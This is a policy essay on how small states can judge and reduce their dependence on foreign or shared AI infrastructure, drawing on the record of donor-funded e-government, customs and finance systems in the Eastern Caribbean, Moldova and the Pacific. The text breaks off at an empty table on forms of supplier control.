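# Small states and shared foreign AI infrastructure: judging and reducing the risk of dependence

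## Why small states share digital systems, and what they give up

Small states are countries with too few people and too little money to staff and fund every public function alone. A government that wants to use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer citizens' questions, translate its laws or pick out suspicious tax returns needs specialised chips, a data centre, a trained model and people who understand all of these. Small states cannot easily pay for all this, so many use AI run by a foreign company, an aid donor or a body that several neighbouring states own together. They get services they could not have built, but they give up some control over how those services work, what they cost and whether they continue.

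### Which states count as small

There is no agreed population limit for a small state. The World Bank's formal threshold is 1.5 million people, but in practice it applies the term to all 50 members of its Small States Forum, ten of which are slightly larger and face similar development problems (*Small States Update*, 2025). The Forum of Small States, a separate and informal grouping at the United Nations, has 108 members, according to the *Small States* page of Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde founded it in New York in 1992 with a threshold of 10 million people, which some members have since outgrown (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, 2026).

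Scholars also disagree about the population limit for a small state, partly because they study different things. *Studying small states*, a review of the field by Thorhallsson (2018), reports that most work in political science and economics sets it at 10 or 15 million. Randma-Liiv (2002), in *Small States and Bureaucracy*, prefers 2 million because her subject is public administration, where the size of the labour market and the closeness of personal ties matter more than influence in world politics. Both limits are useful for judging a foreign AI platform, because a country of eight million may have plenty of database engineers but no influence over a global cloud company, while a country of 80,000 lacks both.

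Governments use the label loosely. Rwanda joined Singapore in September 2024 to launch the *AI Playbook for Small States*, a collection of members' experience with AI policy, but Rwanda's population is above both thresholds. The *RPHC5 Thematic Report* from the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda gives a population of 13.2 million for 2022 and projects 14.4 million for 2026. Rwanda is better treated as a comparison case, because its government recruits from a pool more than a hundred times larger than that of a state of 100,000. A system that Rwandan ministries can run could still overwhelm an island administration.

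### The fixed-cost problem

Much of the cost of a government computer system does not depend on how many people use it. Negotiating the contract, connecting the system to existing records, securing it, adapting it to national law and keeping it running take about as much work for a small population as for a large one. If the fixed cost is F, the population N and the cost of serving each resident v, the yearly cost per head is F/N + v.

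In an invented but plausible case, the fixed cost F is $5 million a year and the cost per resident v is $2. A country of 10 million people then pays $2.50 per head, including 50 cents for the fixed cost. A country of 100,000 pays $52 per head, about 21 times as much, because its fixed cost is $50 per head. Cheaper AI does not close this gap, because it lowers only v. If v fell tenfold, to 20 cents, the larger country would pay $0.70 per head and the smaller one $50.20, about 72 times as much. Small countries can narrow the gap by sharing the fixed cost. Ten countries of 100,000 that ran one system together would pay $7 per head, plus the added cost of cooperating.

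Staffing also places a larger burden per resident on the smaller country. A system that needs twenty specialists takes one resident in 500,000 from the larger country and one in 5,000 from the smaller. A donor can supply the $5 million, but it cannot as easily supply twenty specialists who will still be there in ten years.

There is evidence that this shortage affects how well governments work. In *Capacity constraints and public financial management in small Pacific Island countries*, Haque, Knight and Jayasuriya (2012) ran a regression on 118 countries' scores from a standard international assessment of how governments raise, allocate and account for money. Smaller countries scored worse than larger ones at the same income. After accounting for income and population, the Pacific islands no longer scored worse than other countries, although outsiders often attribute their poor results to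 "culture" or "governance".

The penalty fell mainly on tasks that need specialised skills. *Small isn't always beautiful* (2013), a Devpolicy summary of the work, explains that it was heaviest outside the finance ministry, in the departments that run services. Donors tend to concentrate their technical help in finance ministries, though this pattern suggests the service departments need it more. An AI system for clinics or schools would go to the departments where specialised skills are scarcest.

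Tony Hughes, replying to the summary, disputed this explanation and blamed politics. He argued that ministers in small Pacific states are so close to finance officials that their daily instructions matter more than the budget parliament passed. A regression on national scores cannot fully separate the two explanations, because that closeness is itself a result of size. But the penalty is concentrated in technical tasks, which favours the skills explanation. This pattern also led the economists to recommend that small states plan to import some expertise permanently, because they will never train and keep enough of it at home.

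### One official, several posts

A small civil service needs most of the same types of specialist as a large one, but fewer of each, so one person covers several jobs. Randma-Liiv, drawing on studies of small states in Europe, the Caribbean and the Pacific, describes officials who do the work they trained for and neglect their other duties, and specialists with no colleague in the country who could check their work or suggest a better method. Governments often shape posts around whoever is available. When a ministry creates a new technical job, the new recruit may have to write the job description because nobody else knows enough to do it.

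In a small state's administration, a unit can flourish or collapse because one person changes jobs. Suppose the official who manages a ministry's cloud contract is also its security officer and the only one who knows how the population register connects to the tax system. If she leaves for a bank, or for the supplier, the ministry loses all three functions at once. The service keeps running because the supplier runs it, so the ministry may take months to notice that nobody is supervising it.

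Inspection is especially vulnerable in small states. Small civil services less often have separate posts for planning, inspection and guidance, according to research that Randma-Liiv cites, and officials do this work as part of broader jobs. These are the functions a government most needs when an outsider operates the system. Personal ties add to the difficulty. Sarapuu and a co-author interviewed people involved in developing Estonia's rules on integrity in public office, and conclude that small populations bring more potential for conflicts of interest. The official who reviews a platform may well be the one who chose it, or a relative or old classmate of that person.

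Small states also have advantages. Their officials know each other and pass decisions on quickly, and a government with few offices can put them all on a single information system. But in the financial scores that Haque and colleagues examined, these advantages did not outweigh the shortage of skills.

### Shelter and its price

Small states made up for such weaknesses with outside help long before they had computers. *The Theory of Shelter* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2018) claims that small states need protection and support, which it calls shelter, from larger states and international organisations to prosper. Political shelter is diplomatic or military backing and the protection that international rules give weak states. Economic shelter covers loans, aid, a shared currency or access to a larger market. Societal shelter is the inflow of people, ideas and technical knowledge that a small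 society cannot generate by itself. All three can make a crisis less likely, and can help during one and in the recovery.

Older theories of alliances dealt mostly with armies, but small states also seek help with ordinary weaknesses at home, such as a thinly staffed public administration. The chapter *A theory of shelter* (2018) lists administrative assistance as a form of political shelter and treats imported knowledge as societal shelter. On those definitions, a foreign AI platform provides both, and a free or discounted one also provides economic shelter.

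A provider of shelter may attach conditions, press its own preferences on domestic policy, or draw the small state into disputes it would rather avoid. Membership of international organisations can also exhaust a small administration, which has to send staff to their meetings. Thorhallsson and Steinsson add that a relationship counts as shelter only if its benefits to the small state outweigh the drawbacks. This makes the theory hard to test, because any arrangement that fails this condition is by definition not shelter. It also means that a government cannot justify a platform by calling it shelter. It has to show that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and show this again as terms change.

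Iceland is the best-documented case of a small state losing the shelter of a larger one. The United States signed a defence agreement with Iceland in 1951, paid for the country's defence, and built and ran its international airport and air surveillance system. *A small state in world politics* (Thorhallsson, 2018) recounts that the United States closed its military base in 2006 despite the Icelandic government's firm opposition, and that the Federal Reserve refused the Icelandic central bank's request for a currency swap after Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008. The swap would have supplied dollars in return for Icelandic krónur. The Federal Reserve had offered similar arrangements to Switzerland and the other Nordic countries.

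Iceland had become less important to American strategy, though it had not broken any bargain. The 1951 agreement remained in force even after the people and equipment that had given it practical value were gone.

Iceland had also made sacrifices for its shelter, and it continued to do so. In 2015 its government considered dropping out of Western sanctions on Russia after Russia, which had bought about a tenth of Iceland's marine exports in 2014, retaliated. Iceland kept the sanctions because it depended far more on the United States and NATO for defence and on the European Union for trade.

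Thorhallsson concludes that a small state may get more reliable shelter from a multilateral organisation than from a single protector, because members share the burden and follow common rules. His own evidence is mixed. NATO members took turns patrolling Iceland's airspace, but the European Central Bank and the European Union refused to help Iceland. The Nordic states lent money as part of an international rescue, then helped to block the rescue when Britain and the Netherlands fell out with Iceland over the debts of a failed bank. Iceland was a full member of NATO but had no seat in the European Union, which suggests that a small state needs a say in deciding who gets help. Thorhallsson also advises small states to build some basic expertise at home and keep alternatives open because the provider may leave, and this applies to either kind of provider.

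### The case that small states can bargain

Other scholars start with what small states achieve, and Thorhallsson's review of the field covers several of them. In the 1980s the political scientist Peter Katzenstein argued that small European countries adapted to world markets faster than large ones because governments, unions and employers could agree on a common response. Later studies found that small states influenced the European Union and the United Nations by concentrating on a few core interests and earning a reputation as honest brokers. Another group argues that states have agency, meaning that their ideas about themselves shape what they do, and that weakness does not force them into a single course of action.

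Iceland also supports this side of the argument, having won all four of its "Cod Wars", the fishing disputes with Britain in the decades after the Second World War. Thorhallsson attributes those victories to Iceland's value to the United States. That leverage is hard to classify because it was Iceland's own but came from its protector.

Pong Soon Wu, a doctoral researcher in Singapore, applies the agency view to AI in RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025). He describes small states making themselves hard to replace in the supply chain, specialising, and hedging between American and Chinese firms. His main example is Singapore, which hosts more than 70 data centres and over 25 undersea cables. Google has committed more than $850 million there and Amazon's cloud business about $9.4 billion, while Singapore also partners with Huawei and Alibaba. Wu quotes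 a regional AI developer on the fear behind this strategy: "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?"

The argument is persuasive for the countries he names, but most of them (Singapore, Switzerland, Ireland and the Nordic states) are rich and have several million people each. Only Estonia falls below the World Bank's threshold for small states. To bargain, a state needs something a supplier wants, such as a location, capital, a market or a useful reputation. Hedging also adds a fixed amount of work, because two suppliers mean two contracts, two security reviews and two sets of skills, all handled by the same few officials. A very small state would be unwise to plan on having Singapore's options, but it can still act on parts of this advice, for example by bargaining jointly with its neighbours or by refusing terms that would shut out a second supplier.

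### The layers of an AI service and four ways to obtain one

An AI service consists of several layers, and a different organisation can control each one. The chips do the calculations. The data centre houses them and supplies power, cooling and network connections. The model is the trained program that produces text, predictions or decisions. The application is what a clerk or citizen uses, such as a chat window on the tax office's website. The data include the state's records and whatever users type in. The staff install, monitor and correct the system.

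No small state will own every layer of AI infrastructure, and hardly any large one does. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the layers from minerals to governance and concludes that almost no country can control them all. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies whom it depends on at each layer, spreads the risk over several suppliers, and insists on technical standards that let it move services between them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft fund Brookings and CEPS, the two institutes behind the report, and would lose business if governments built their own systems. The institutes say that donations do not influence their findings, and the economics of small states would lead to much the same conclusion.

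Separating the layers also helps states assess sales material. Yew and colleagues document how technology companies market "sovereign" chips, clouds and models to governments. A data centre on national soil is a real gain in one layer, but its chips, models and maintenance engineers may still come from abroad.

Small states obtain AI services in four main ways.

In a **company deal**, an AI company supplies a government or its citizens directly, often free or at a discount at first. OpenAI announced an education version of ChatGPT for Estonia in early 2025, and late that year the maker of the chatbot Grok announced a programme with El Salvador's public schools. The company normally holds every layer up to the application.

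With a **donor platform**, a foreign government, development bank or aid agency pays for the system and often chooses it. The sums are large for small states. The World Bank alone had about $400 million in active digital projects in small states in its 2025 financial year. The funder may withdraw before the system needs replacing.

A **regional pool** is a system that several states own, fund or govern together. Bocconi University's *Small states smart solutions* describes how the small islands of the Eastern Caribbean share a central bank and a telecommunications regulator, and train civil servants jointly. Pools need a budget and a way to settle disagreements among their members.

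**Local hosting** means running a model on computers that the state controls. The model is usually open-weight, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's continuing consent. The state holds the data, the application and a copy of the model. It still buys the chips abroad, and it needs more skilled staff of its own than in the other three arrangements.

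Projects often combine regional pooling with donor funding. In the Pacific, the World Bank backs a plan to make Fiji a medical hub for Kiribati, Tonga and Tuvalu, with shared telehealth tools that the partners build once.

### Lock-in and institutional capacity

Whichever arrangement a state chooses, dependence and lock-in matter for years afterwards. A state is locked in when leaving a supplier would cost so much that it accepts worse terms than it could get elsewhere. If moving would cost $2 million, a supplier can charge up to $400,000 a year more than a rival for five years before the state would save money by moving. A ministry that relies on a foreign translation service every day is dependent but not locked in if it could switch to another within a week.

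Institutional capacity is a state's ability to run, check, change and replace a system with its own staff and rules after outside help ends. A single platform can easily increase both capacity and lock-in, though people often talk as if more of one must mean less of the other. A ministry's staff learn to run the platform, rewrite forms and procedures to suit it, and fill it with years of records in the supplier's format. Each of these changes improves the ministry's work but also makes leaving more expensive. Staff get better at running this particular system, but may not gain the knowledge needed to judge or replace it.

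Training from a supplier can bring both skills and dependence. In India the chipmaker Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers, according to Yew and colleagues. The training gives developers a valuable skill and their employers a reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips. India is not a small state, but the effect does not depend on size. The same paper draws a parallel with oil. From the 1970s new contracts gave producing countries more formal ownership and control, but governments without the expertise to scrutinise the companies' operations had little real authority over them.

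In a small civil service, both effects can occur in the same person. The official who masters the platform is usually the only one able to compare it with a competitor, and she has good personal reasons to prefer it because her knowledge of it makes her indispensable.

If Haque and colleagues are right that very small states will always need some expertise from abroad, every platform, including the good ones, would fail a test that required national staff to do everything. A state can run a system by hiring and supervising the firm that operates it. It is harder to hand over the work of checking the system and deciding when to replace it, because the state then has nobody of its own to tell it that the terms have become bad. A ministry can use foreign contractors for decades without lock-in, provided that two or three of its own officials know enough to judge the work and run a tender for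 a successor.

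## What earlier donor-funded and shared government systems left behind

A government that receives an offer of shared AI should first find out what became of similar projects. Checking costs little. Development banks publish status reports, completion reports and later reviews of what they fund, and one official can read the set for a single project in a day or two. Most of these documents deal with whether a project delivered what it promised its funder. A small state needs to know what remained afterwards, and can put the same four questions to every project:

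- Did the service run after the funding ended?
- Who paid for upkeep?
- Who could change the software?
- Did the trained staff stay?

A service's survival and a ministry's ability to manage it often don't go together. A supplier can keep a service running for years even though the ministry cannot change a form without a new contract. A ministry with excellent staff can also lose a service because nobody budgeted for the licence.

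### The Eastern Caribbean e-government project

The closest precedent for a platform shared by very small states is the E-Government for Regional Integration Project. It served the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS), whose six independent members are Grenada, Dominica, St Lucia, Antigua and Barbuda, St Vincent and the Grenadines, and St Kitts and Nevis. Together they have just over 600,000 people. They already shared a currency and a central bank, so they had more practice cooperating than most groups of small states.

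Sources disagree about how many of the six countries borrowed. OECS (2016) lists all six as recipients of World Bank soft loans. *Regional Program Evaluation of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States* (2016), by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, covers lending from mid-2005 to mid-2014 and counts four. Dominica, Grenada and St Lucia took credits totalling $7.2 million in the Bank's 2008 financial year, and St Vincent joined two years later. The evaluation's volume of appendices gives St Vincent's credit as $2.3 million in a table and $3.2 million in the text, so the four credits totalled either $9.5 million or $10.4 million. The count of four is more credible because the evaluation identifies a credit for each country, and because Antigua and St Kitts were too rich for the Bank's cheapest loans.

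Each borrower signed its own loan, and a regional e-government unit at the OECS Secretariat ran the project for all of them. In January 2009 the Parliament of Grenada's *E-Government Regional Integration Project, Loan Authorisation Act* (2009) allowed the finance minister to borrow EC$6.5 million, about US$2.4 million, for online services that would exploit economies of scale. The countries were to share applications for filing taxes, identifying citizens and buying medicines, along with common rules, including a framework for exchanging data between agencies and a set of model laws. One of the model laws was a data protection bill, which the OECS's *Data Protection Act* page presents as a companion to a bill on electronic transactions.

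The expected savings were hard to obtain. The project ran late, few firms bid, and their bids were well above the estimates. Even pooled together, the four customers were too small to attract much competition.

The World Bank restructured the project twice. Among other changes, its staff rewrote the indicators to match the project's outcomes and outputs, according to the summary of the completion report in *E-government for Regional Integration Project* (2014). The report rated the outcome, the Bank's performance and the borrowers' performance "moderately satisfactory", and the risk to the project's results "moderate".

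That grade is weaker than it sounds. The Bank's own staff write completion reports, and they graded this project partly against measures that had changed during the project. "Moderately satisfactory" is also a modest mark by the Bank's standards. *Financial Management Information Systems*, a World Bank study of its projects to computerise government finance, reports that the Bank and its borrowers earned "satisfactory" or better for their performance in 61% of cases, so the Eastern Caribbean project would have fallen among the other 39%.

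The evaluators looked at the project again in 2015, soon after it closed, and published their findings in 2016. The Bank had aimed for four major new online services by 2014, up from none in 2009, and counted nine. That count didn't measure how many people used the services. Taxpayers in the participating countries could file online, but few did, particularly where the government was still building a way to pay online. Filing from home saved little time for people who still had to queue to pay.

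The regional unit fared worse. The World Bank's evaluators wrote that it had "largely been disbanded since project closure", and cited it as an example of why they doubted whether skills built inside regional bodies would last. Governments in the region could easily see what such bodies cost, but not their benefits. For the four questions, the unit's disbanding is the most important finding about the project, because the people who had specified, bought and managed the shared systems for all four countries had mostly gone within about a year. The evaluators did not report who took over the upkeep or who had the right to change the software.

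One shared system did take hold. The islands were using the project's electronic platform to buy medicines and publish the winning bids online, and the evaluators credited it with making purchasing more efficient and transparent. The platform belonged to an existing OECS office, which had been buying medicines jointly for member states since 1986 and covers its costs with a charge on each order. When the loan ended, that office still had staff, income and a reason to use the platform. Online tax filing and identity cards had no such regional owner.

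The evaluators also found that governments preferred projects they ran themselves, because these fitted local needs better and gave ministries a stake in the result. But the regional projects that closed during the period had slightly better ratings on average than single-country ones, though there were only a handful. The Bank also had reason to combine countries because, by the evaluators' rough measure, each dollar lent to these islands cost about 13 times the Bank's average to prepare and 11 times to supervise. Donors face the same fixed-cost problem as small states, and a donor that finds a country expensive to serve may be slow to return when the country's system needs replacing.

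### The successor project

In 2019, five years after the completion report, the World Bank's staff were planning another project for the same four countries. The Bank's *Project Information Document* (2019) described a region with weak, underfunded digital agencies, little bargaining power with vendors, and too little cooperation to set common standards or pool scarce resources. The first project had set out to fix much of this. St Lucia, whose government portal had been one of that project's early successes, ranked 148th of 193 countries in the United Nations' index of online services. Things might have been worse without the first project, but it had not left behind agencies that could continue its work.

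In June 2020 the Bank approved the $94 million Caribbean Digital Transformation Project, roughly nine times the size of the first project. This time national ministries run most of the work and the OECS Commission has a smaller regional role, which fits what governments had told the evaluators they wanted.

Progress has been slow. The World Bank's latest *Implementation Status & Results Report* (2025) dates from February 2025, when 56 of the project's 72 months had passed and the countries had drawn about $37 million, or 39% of the money. The Bank's staff rated progress "moderately satisfactory" and the risk to the project "substantial". They also rated the risk from the institutions' capacity to implement and sustain the work "substantial", as they had at approval.

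National components were ahead of shared ones. Dominica had all 12 of its planned government functions on a common national platform, though St Vincent had only 6 of 16. One of the four countries had a working cyberattack response team. The regional training programme had trained nobody against a target of 300, while the national programmes had trained 1,759 people. Most of the indicators count activity like this, and none tracks who will pay for the platforms after the credits close or how many of the people trained stay in public service.

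Some of the indicators were also poorly set. Planners gave St Vincent a target of 45% of people online by 2026, believing that only 22% were online in 2020. Revised figures put the 2020 share at 63.4%, so the country had passed its target before the project began. The Bank's staff proposed raising the target to 80%.

Identity systems are the clearest example of how little carried over. The Sun (Dominica)'s *Government Moves to Implement Multipurpose ID Cards* reported at the time that Dominica was to become the first country in the Eastern Caribbean with a multipurpose identity card under the first project. The evaluators later credited that project with "inroads" on identification. In February 2025 Dominica and St Vincent were buying digital identity and civil registry systems under the second project, so two rounds of borrowing have paid for work on the same function.

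St Vincent officially launched the project only in May 2024, nearly four years after approval (Government of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, *Caribbean Digital Transformation Project officially launched in SVG*, 2024). In January 2026, five months before the planned closing date, officials were still reviewing the laws and policies the registry would need (Government of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, *CARDTP Civil Registry and Unique Identification Legislative and Policy Review Workshop*, 2026). A team from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers then came to the country for seven days of working sessions on the new systems (Biometric Update, *St Vincent advances digital ID, civil registry overhaul*).

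The Early Warning System's *Caribbean Digital Transformation Project* page lists a further Bank loan of $5.57 million, approved in June 2025. The credits were due to close on 22 June 2026, but the work has evidently run past that date, since DevelopmentAid's *Caribbean Digital Transformation Project* (2026) carries a tender posted that August for a firm to build St Lucia a digital wallet. An official in one of these countries could still use the remaining time to ask which budget will pay for the identity system and who will be able to alter it once the consultants leave, questions that the first project's planners left open.

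### Customs software, finance licences and shared experts

Customs software has the best survival record in the region. ASYCUDA, developed by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, handles cargo manifests, customs declarations and the related accounts. Dominica and Grenada used World Bank credits to replace older versions with a web-based one, and St Lucia made the same change more slowly because of technical faults. Grenada's upgrade cost $1.15 million against a budget of $0.85 million, and the project cut other activities to cover the difference. Processing became faster and eventually paperless in all three countries.

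The evaluators found a likely link between the new systems and shorter import and export times, as measured by the Bank's *Doing Business* index. The data don't support a firmer conclusion. Grenada improved most, but it also received separate advice on trade logistics, so not all of its improvement can be attributed to the software. The Bank later abandoned the index after investigators found that staff had altered data for some countries, none of them in the Caribbean.

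ASYCUDA probably lasts because governments need it to collect revenue. Taxes on trade supply more than half of government revenue in these islands, so a finance minister notices within days if customs stops working. Customs work also varies little between countries, and UNCTAD maintains the core program for many governments at once. Each state depends on UNCTAD for major changes, and upgrades still tend to wait for outside money. But UNCTAD answers to its member states and has no shareholders, so a sudden price rise is less likely.

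SmartStream, the commercial software that several Caribbean treasuries use to manage public money, posed a different problem because each small treasury was buying it from the same vendor. The Supporting Economic Management in the Caribbean programme, with about $19 million from Canada, aimed to bring the tax, customs and finance systems of 12 countries closer together. The Bank also gave a grant of about $0.2 million to help some of those countries negotiate their SmartStream licences jointly.

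Joint negotiation suits small states well in principle because it is cheap and needs no shared data centre or staff. The evaluators recorded that the grant supported the negotiations, but not what price the countries obtained or what terms they got on changing the software. The 2019 planning document still listed weak bargaining power with vendors among the region's problems, so any gain was limited.

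The programme's second phase was to include a computer support centre for all 12 countries, which would have employed the maintenance specialists whom no single island could keep. Donors had found it easier to fund installing systems than to fund the people who maintain them. In 2016 the evaluators warned that current and expected funding was unlikely to meet the programme's targets. The Early Warning System's *SEMCAR Budget and Revenue Systems Enhancement Project* entry lists a World Bank project for budget and revenue systems in Belize and five of the OECS states as "canceled".

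The Caribbean Regional Technical Assistance Centre (CARTAC) supplies advisers instead of software. The International Monetary Fund created it in 1999, and since 2001 it has advised governments across the region on tax, customs and budgeting. By 2016, Barbados, the host, and 19 other countries had contributed to its costs, alongside Canada, Britain, Australia, Ireland, the European Union and several development agencies and banks.

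Because many parties paid, the scheme could survive the loss of any one of them. One contributor was the United States Agency for International Development, which the American government closed in 2025. But Canada paid the largest share and also funded the finance programme, so two of the region's main shared schemes depended heavily on one foreign budget. The Government of Canada (2018) reviewed its Caribbean programme for 2011/12 to 2016/17 and recommended a plan for building knowledge sharing and capacity building into daily operations, which suggests that they were not yet routine.

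CARTAC also changes what the fourth question means, because a ministry does not have to keep a rare specialist if it can call on one at a shared centre. Haque and colleagues similarly advise small states to plan to import some expertise permanently. The centre's long life is evidence that governments and donors valued it. Its effect on the quality of tax or budget offices is harder to establish, because many other programmes worked in them too.

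The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility, an insurance pool that pays governments quickly after hurricanes, earthquakes and heavy rain, is the clearest example of users taking over costs from donors. Donors provided its starting capital, and the World Bank paid the premiums of four Eastern Caribbean states for the first two and a half years. Afterwards every member except Haiti paid its own. The subsidy had a known end date, each member chose its level of cover, and commercial insurers could not offer these states the same product at a reasonable price. A shared computer system could copy the first two features, but it can copy the third only where no cheaper alternative exists.

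### Moldova and the Pacific

Moldova is much larger than the islands, with about 2.4 million people, so it could create its own specialist digital office. A $20 million World Bank credit paid for its Governance e-Transformation Project. The Bank's own *Implementation Completion and Results Report* (2017) describes the results. The government had its own strong reasons to want the project. According to the Independent Evaluation Group's *Implementation Completion Report (ICR) Review*, governance problems had made people distrust public authorities and may have reduced state revenue, and the government's programme for 2011 to 2014 made online government a priority as a step towards economic integration with the European Union.

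Moldova does fairly well on the four questions. The government centre that led the work became a permanent state agency, which still looks after the shared login, signature and payment services that ministries use. The Bank lent for a follow-up project in 2018, so the services have survived with continuing aid. The comparison with the Eastern Caribbean is still useful because Moldova put its experts in a state office, while the islands put theirs in a project unit.

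Matthew Dornan and Tess Newton Cain, in *Regional Service Delivery among Pacific Island Countries* (2014), assessed attempts to share services after Pacific leaders adopted a plan for closer cooperation in 2005. They found that few pooled services had taken hold, despite a strong case on paper, and argued that supporters had underestimated the difficulties. Ministers who join a pool have to give up control and pay for staff in another country's capital, and the members that are easiest to serve may get most of the benefits. The study compares cases and does not estimate savings, so it is better evidence of why pools stall than of how much a working one is worth. Some older Pacific bodies have lasted for decades, including the regional university and the agency that helps islands manage their tuna fisheries, both of which do work that members could hardly do alone.

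| System | Ran after funding ended? | Who paid for upkeep? | Who could change the software? | Did trained staff stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Caribbean e-government project | In part: medicine buying in use, online tax filing little used | Not reported | Not reported | Mostly not, in the regional unit |
| Caribbean Digital Transformation Project | Too early to judge | World Bank credits so far | Not reported; consultants involved in identity work | No indicator |
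| ASYCUDA customs software | Yes | Governments, with donor money for upgrades | UNCTAD for the core program | Not reported |
| SmartStream finance software | Yes | Governments, with Canadian support | The vendor | Planned support centre lacked secure funding |
| CARTAC | Yes, 15 years by 2016 | Many donors and member states | Does not apply | The centre supplies the experts |
| Moldova eTransformation | Yes, with further aid | The state and the World Bank | The state's own agency, with contractors | The unit became permanent |
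| Pacific pooled services | In few cases | Often donors | Mostly not software | Varied |

The column on changing the software has the fewest entries, although it is the most relevant to lock-in. Evaluators rarely collected this information, so a government that wants it will have to ask the ministries concerned.

### The gap between design and reality

Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester estimated in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003) that 35% of e-government projects in developing countries failed totally, meaning that nobody used the system or users abandoned it at once. Another 50% failed partially, by missing major goals or causing serious unwanted effects, and 15% succeeded. These percentages come from a limited set of case reports, so they are not reliable odds for any particular project.

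Heeks argues that every design contains assumptions about the place where people will use it. A designer may assume that records are complete, that offices have reliable power, or that managers want decisions to follow a rule. More of these assumptions will be wrong if the designers work far away, and the wider the gap between the design and local reality, the more likely the project is to fail. He compares design and reality on seven points: information, technology, processes, objectives and values, staffing and skills, management systems and structures, and other resources such as time and money. Officials score each gap from 0 to 10 and add up the scores. In his scheme, a total above 56 means almost certain failure without changes, and one below 15 means probable success.

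Among the Caribbean cases, online tax filing had a gap in processes because the design assumed that people could also pay online. Grenada had a gap in resources. It passed a procurement law in 2007 but never managed to apply it because it could not afford the offices the law required. Customs software had small gaps on most points because importers everywhere file similar documents.

The most instructive case is a World Bank welfare project in Dominica, which helped to introduce a database of claimants and a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from easily observed facts. The government stopped using both once the project closed, because it had realised that the formula would deny benefits to elderly people above the poverty line, which was politically impossible, and would qualify more people for cash than the budget could support. The software worked as its designers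 intended, but they had not checked whether ministers could accept the results, and the evaluators faulted the project for this omission.

Designers can also close a gap during a project. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Implementation Completion Report (ICR) Review* of Tonga's Digital Government Support Project describes how the project dropped its plan for a new secure network and government cloud. It built a platform to connect existing systems, upgraded the data centre, and improved the national portal instead of replacing it. A change like this may make the system usable, even though it looks like a setback in a status report.

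Heeks's account is weaker on what happens after the funder leaves. Donor money and foreign consultants fill gaps in staffing and resources while a project runs, but the gaps reopen when it closes. A ministry can allow for this by scoring an offer twice, once with the donor's team present and once for the year after closure. Suppose it gives a platform gap scores of 3 for information, 4 for technology, 8 for processes, 2 for objectives and 5 for management. With the donor's team present, staffing scores 2 and other resources 1, for a total of 25, which in Heeks's scheme points to partial failure at worst. For the year after closure, with the same software, the ministry might score staffing at 8 and other resources at 7. That raises the total to 37, in the range where the whole project might fail.

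Someone can always find a gap to explain a failure afterward, so the scores are most useful when officials write them down before signing. A small gap also does not protect against lock-in, because the adjustments that close the gap make the system harder to leave.

### What the evaluators could not measure

None of these evaluations had a comparison group, so nobody knows how many online services the islands would have built without the project. The evaluators examined the Eastern Caribbean project soon after it closed, and the Bank has published no later study tracing each of the project's applications. The record for the following years is indirect and comes from what the same governments next asked to buy. These requests are some evidence of how the systems fared, but a country may replace a system because it failed or because it worked well enough to justify a better one.

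Evaluators also did not calculate a staff retention rate for any of the projects here. The scattered findings on staffing are consistent with Randma-Liiv's account of units that flourish or collapse with one person. In a separate programme in the 2000s, the Bank set out to train at least five civil servants in each OECS country in financial management and procurement by mid-2009, and missed the target. In Grenada, a grant-funded unit set up in the cabinet office to monitor government programmes later stopped operating.

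The largest omission from the evaluations is political influence. The evaluators asked whether projects met their objectives, and treated a lender's pressure on policy as part of the method. For example, St Lucia's $12 million loan in the Bank's 2010 financial year came with "prior actions", steps the government had to take before the Bank released the money. One was to begin installing the new version of ASYCUDA, and another was to hold down the wage bill by ending funding for vacant posts and avoiding new ones.

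Both conditions had a rationale, since the country's debt was high and its customs system was old. But together they required a small civil service to take on a new system while limiting its ability to hire people to run it. The evaluators listed one condition under customs and the other under human resources, and did not discuss the tension between them. They also could not tell whether St Lucia would have chosen the same software at the same time without the loan. An official reading such a report should look up the loan's conditions as well as its results.

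The institutional problems of these earlier systems apply almost unchanged to AI. AI suppliers will not find a market of a few hundred thousand people any more attractive than earlier vendors did, and a project unit that employs AI specialists can dissolve as quickly as one that employed database managers. The systems that lasted had a permanent office that owned the service, income that did not depend on a grant, and a task that the government had to perform every day. These features should help AI systems last too.

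AI differs from these earlier systems in ways that mostly raise the risk. Grenada could keep using an outdated version of its customs software until it found the money to upgrade. But a ministry that uses an AI model over the internet loses access when its account lapses, and the supplier may replace the model even while the ministry is paying. A missing tax form is easy to notice, but an AI system can keep giving fluent answers that are wrong, so someone has to keep testing it, as well as repairing it, after the installers have left.

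AI could help a small office write and fix its own software, which few of these ministries could do in 2010. That would improve the answer to the third question for applications that the state controls. It would not help with a model held by a supplier, or in a case like Dominica's, where the formula worked as its designers intended but ministers rejected the results.

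## How a supplier, its government or a funder can exert control

The Eastern Caribbean's shared systems declined because governments had not budgeted for their upkeep or kept the people who ran them, not because anyone set out to take them away. But a foreign company, the government that regulates it or the donor that funds it can also stop or change a service on purpose.

Research on this kind of control often starts from *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which argues that the networks carrying money, goods and information tend to grow around a few hubs. It argues that a government with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from whatever flows through it (the chokepoint effect) and can also collect information about everyone who uses it (the panopticon effect). The government also needs domestic laws and agencies that can compel the firms running the hub. In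 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could do both with the messages banks use to move money, but that the United States could only monitor internet use, because it had no institution able to order that other countries lose access.

AI services have similar hubs. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and that all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work Farrell and Newman dispute, argued that global networks have several hubs and that dependence runs in both directions. A small state can at least choose between American and Chinese AI suppliers, but a country of 100,000 people depends on its supplier much more than the supplier depends on it.

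An AI supplier can cut off service and monitor how it is used. It also steers users by deciding how the model behaves for everyone. A supplier or government can attach conditions to continued supply. A ministry would notice some of these forms of control more easily than others.

| Form of control | What the outsider does | What the ministry notices |
|---|---|---|
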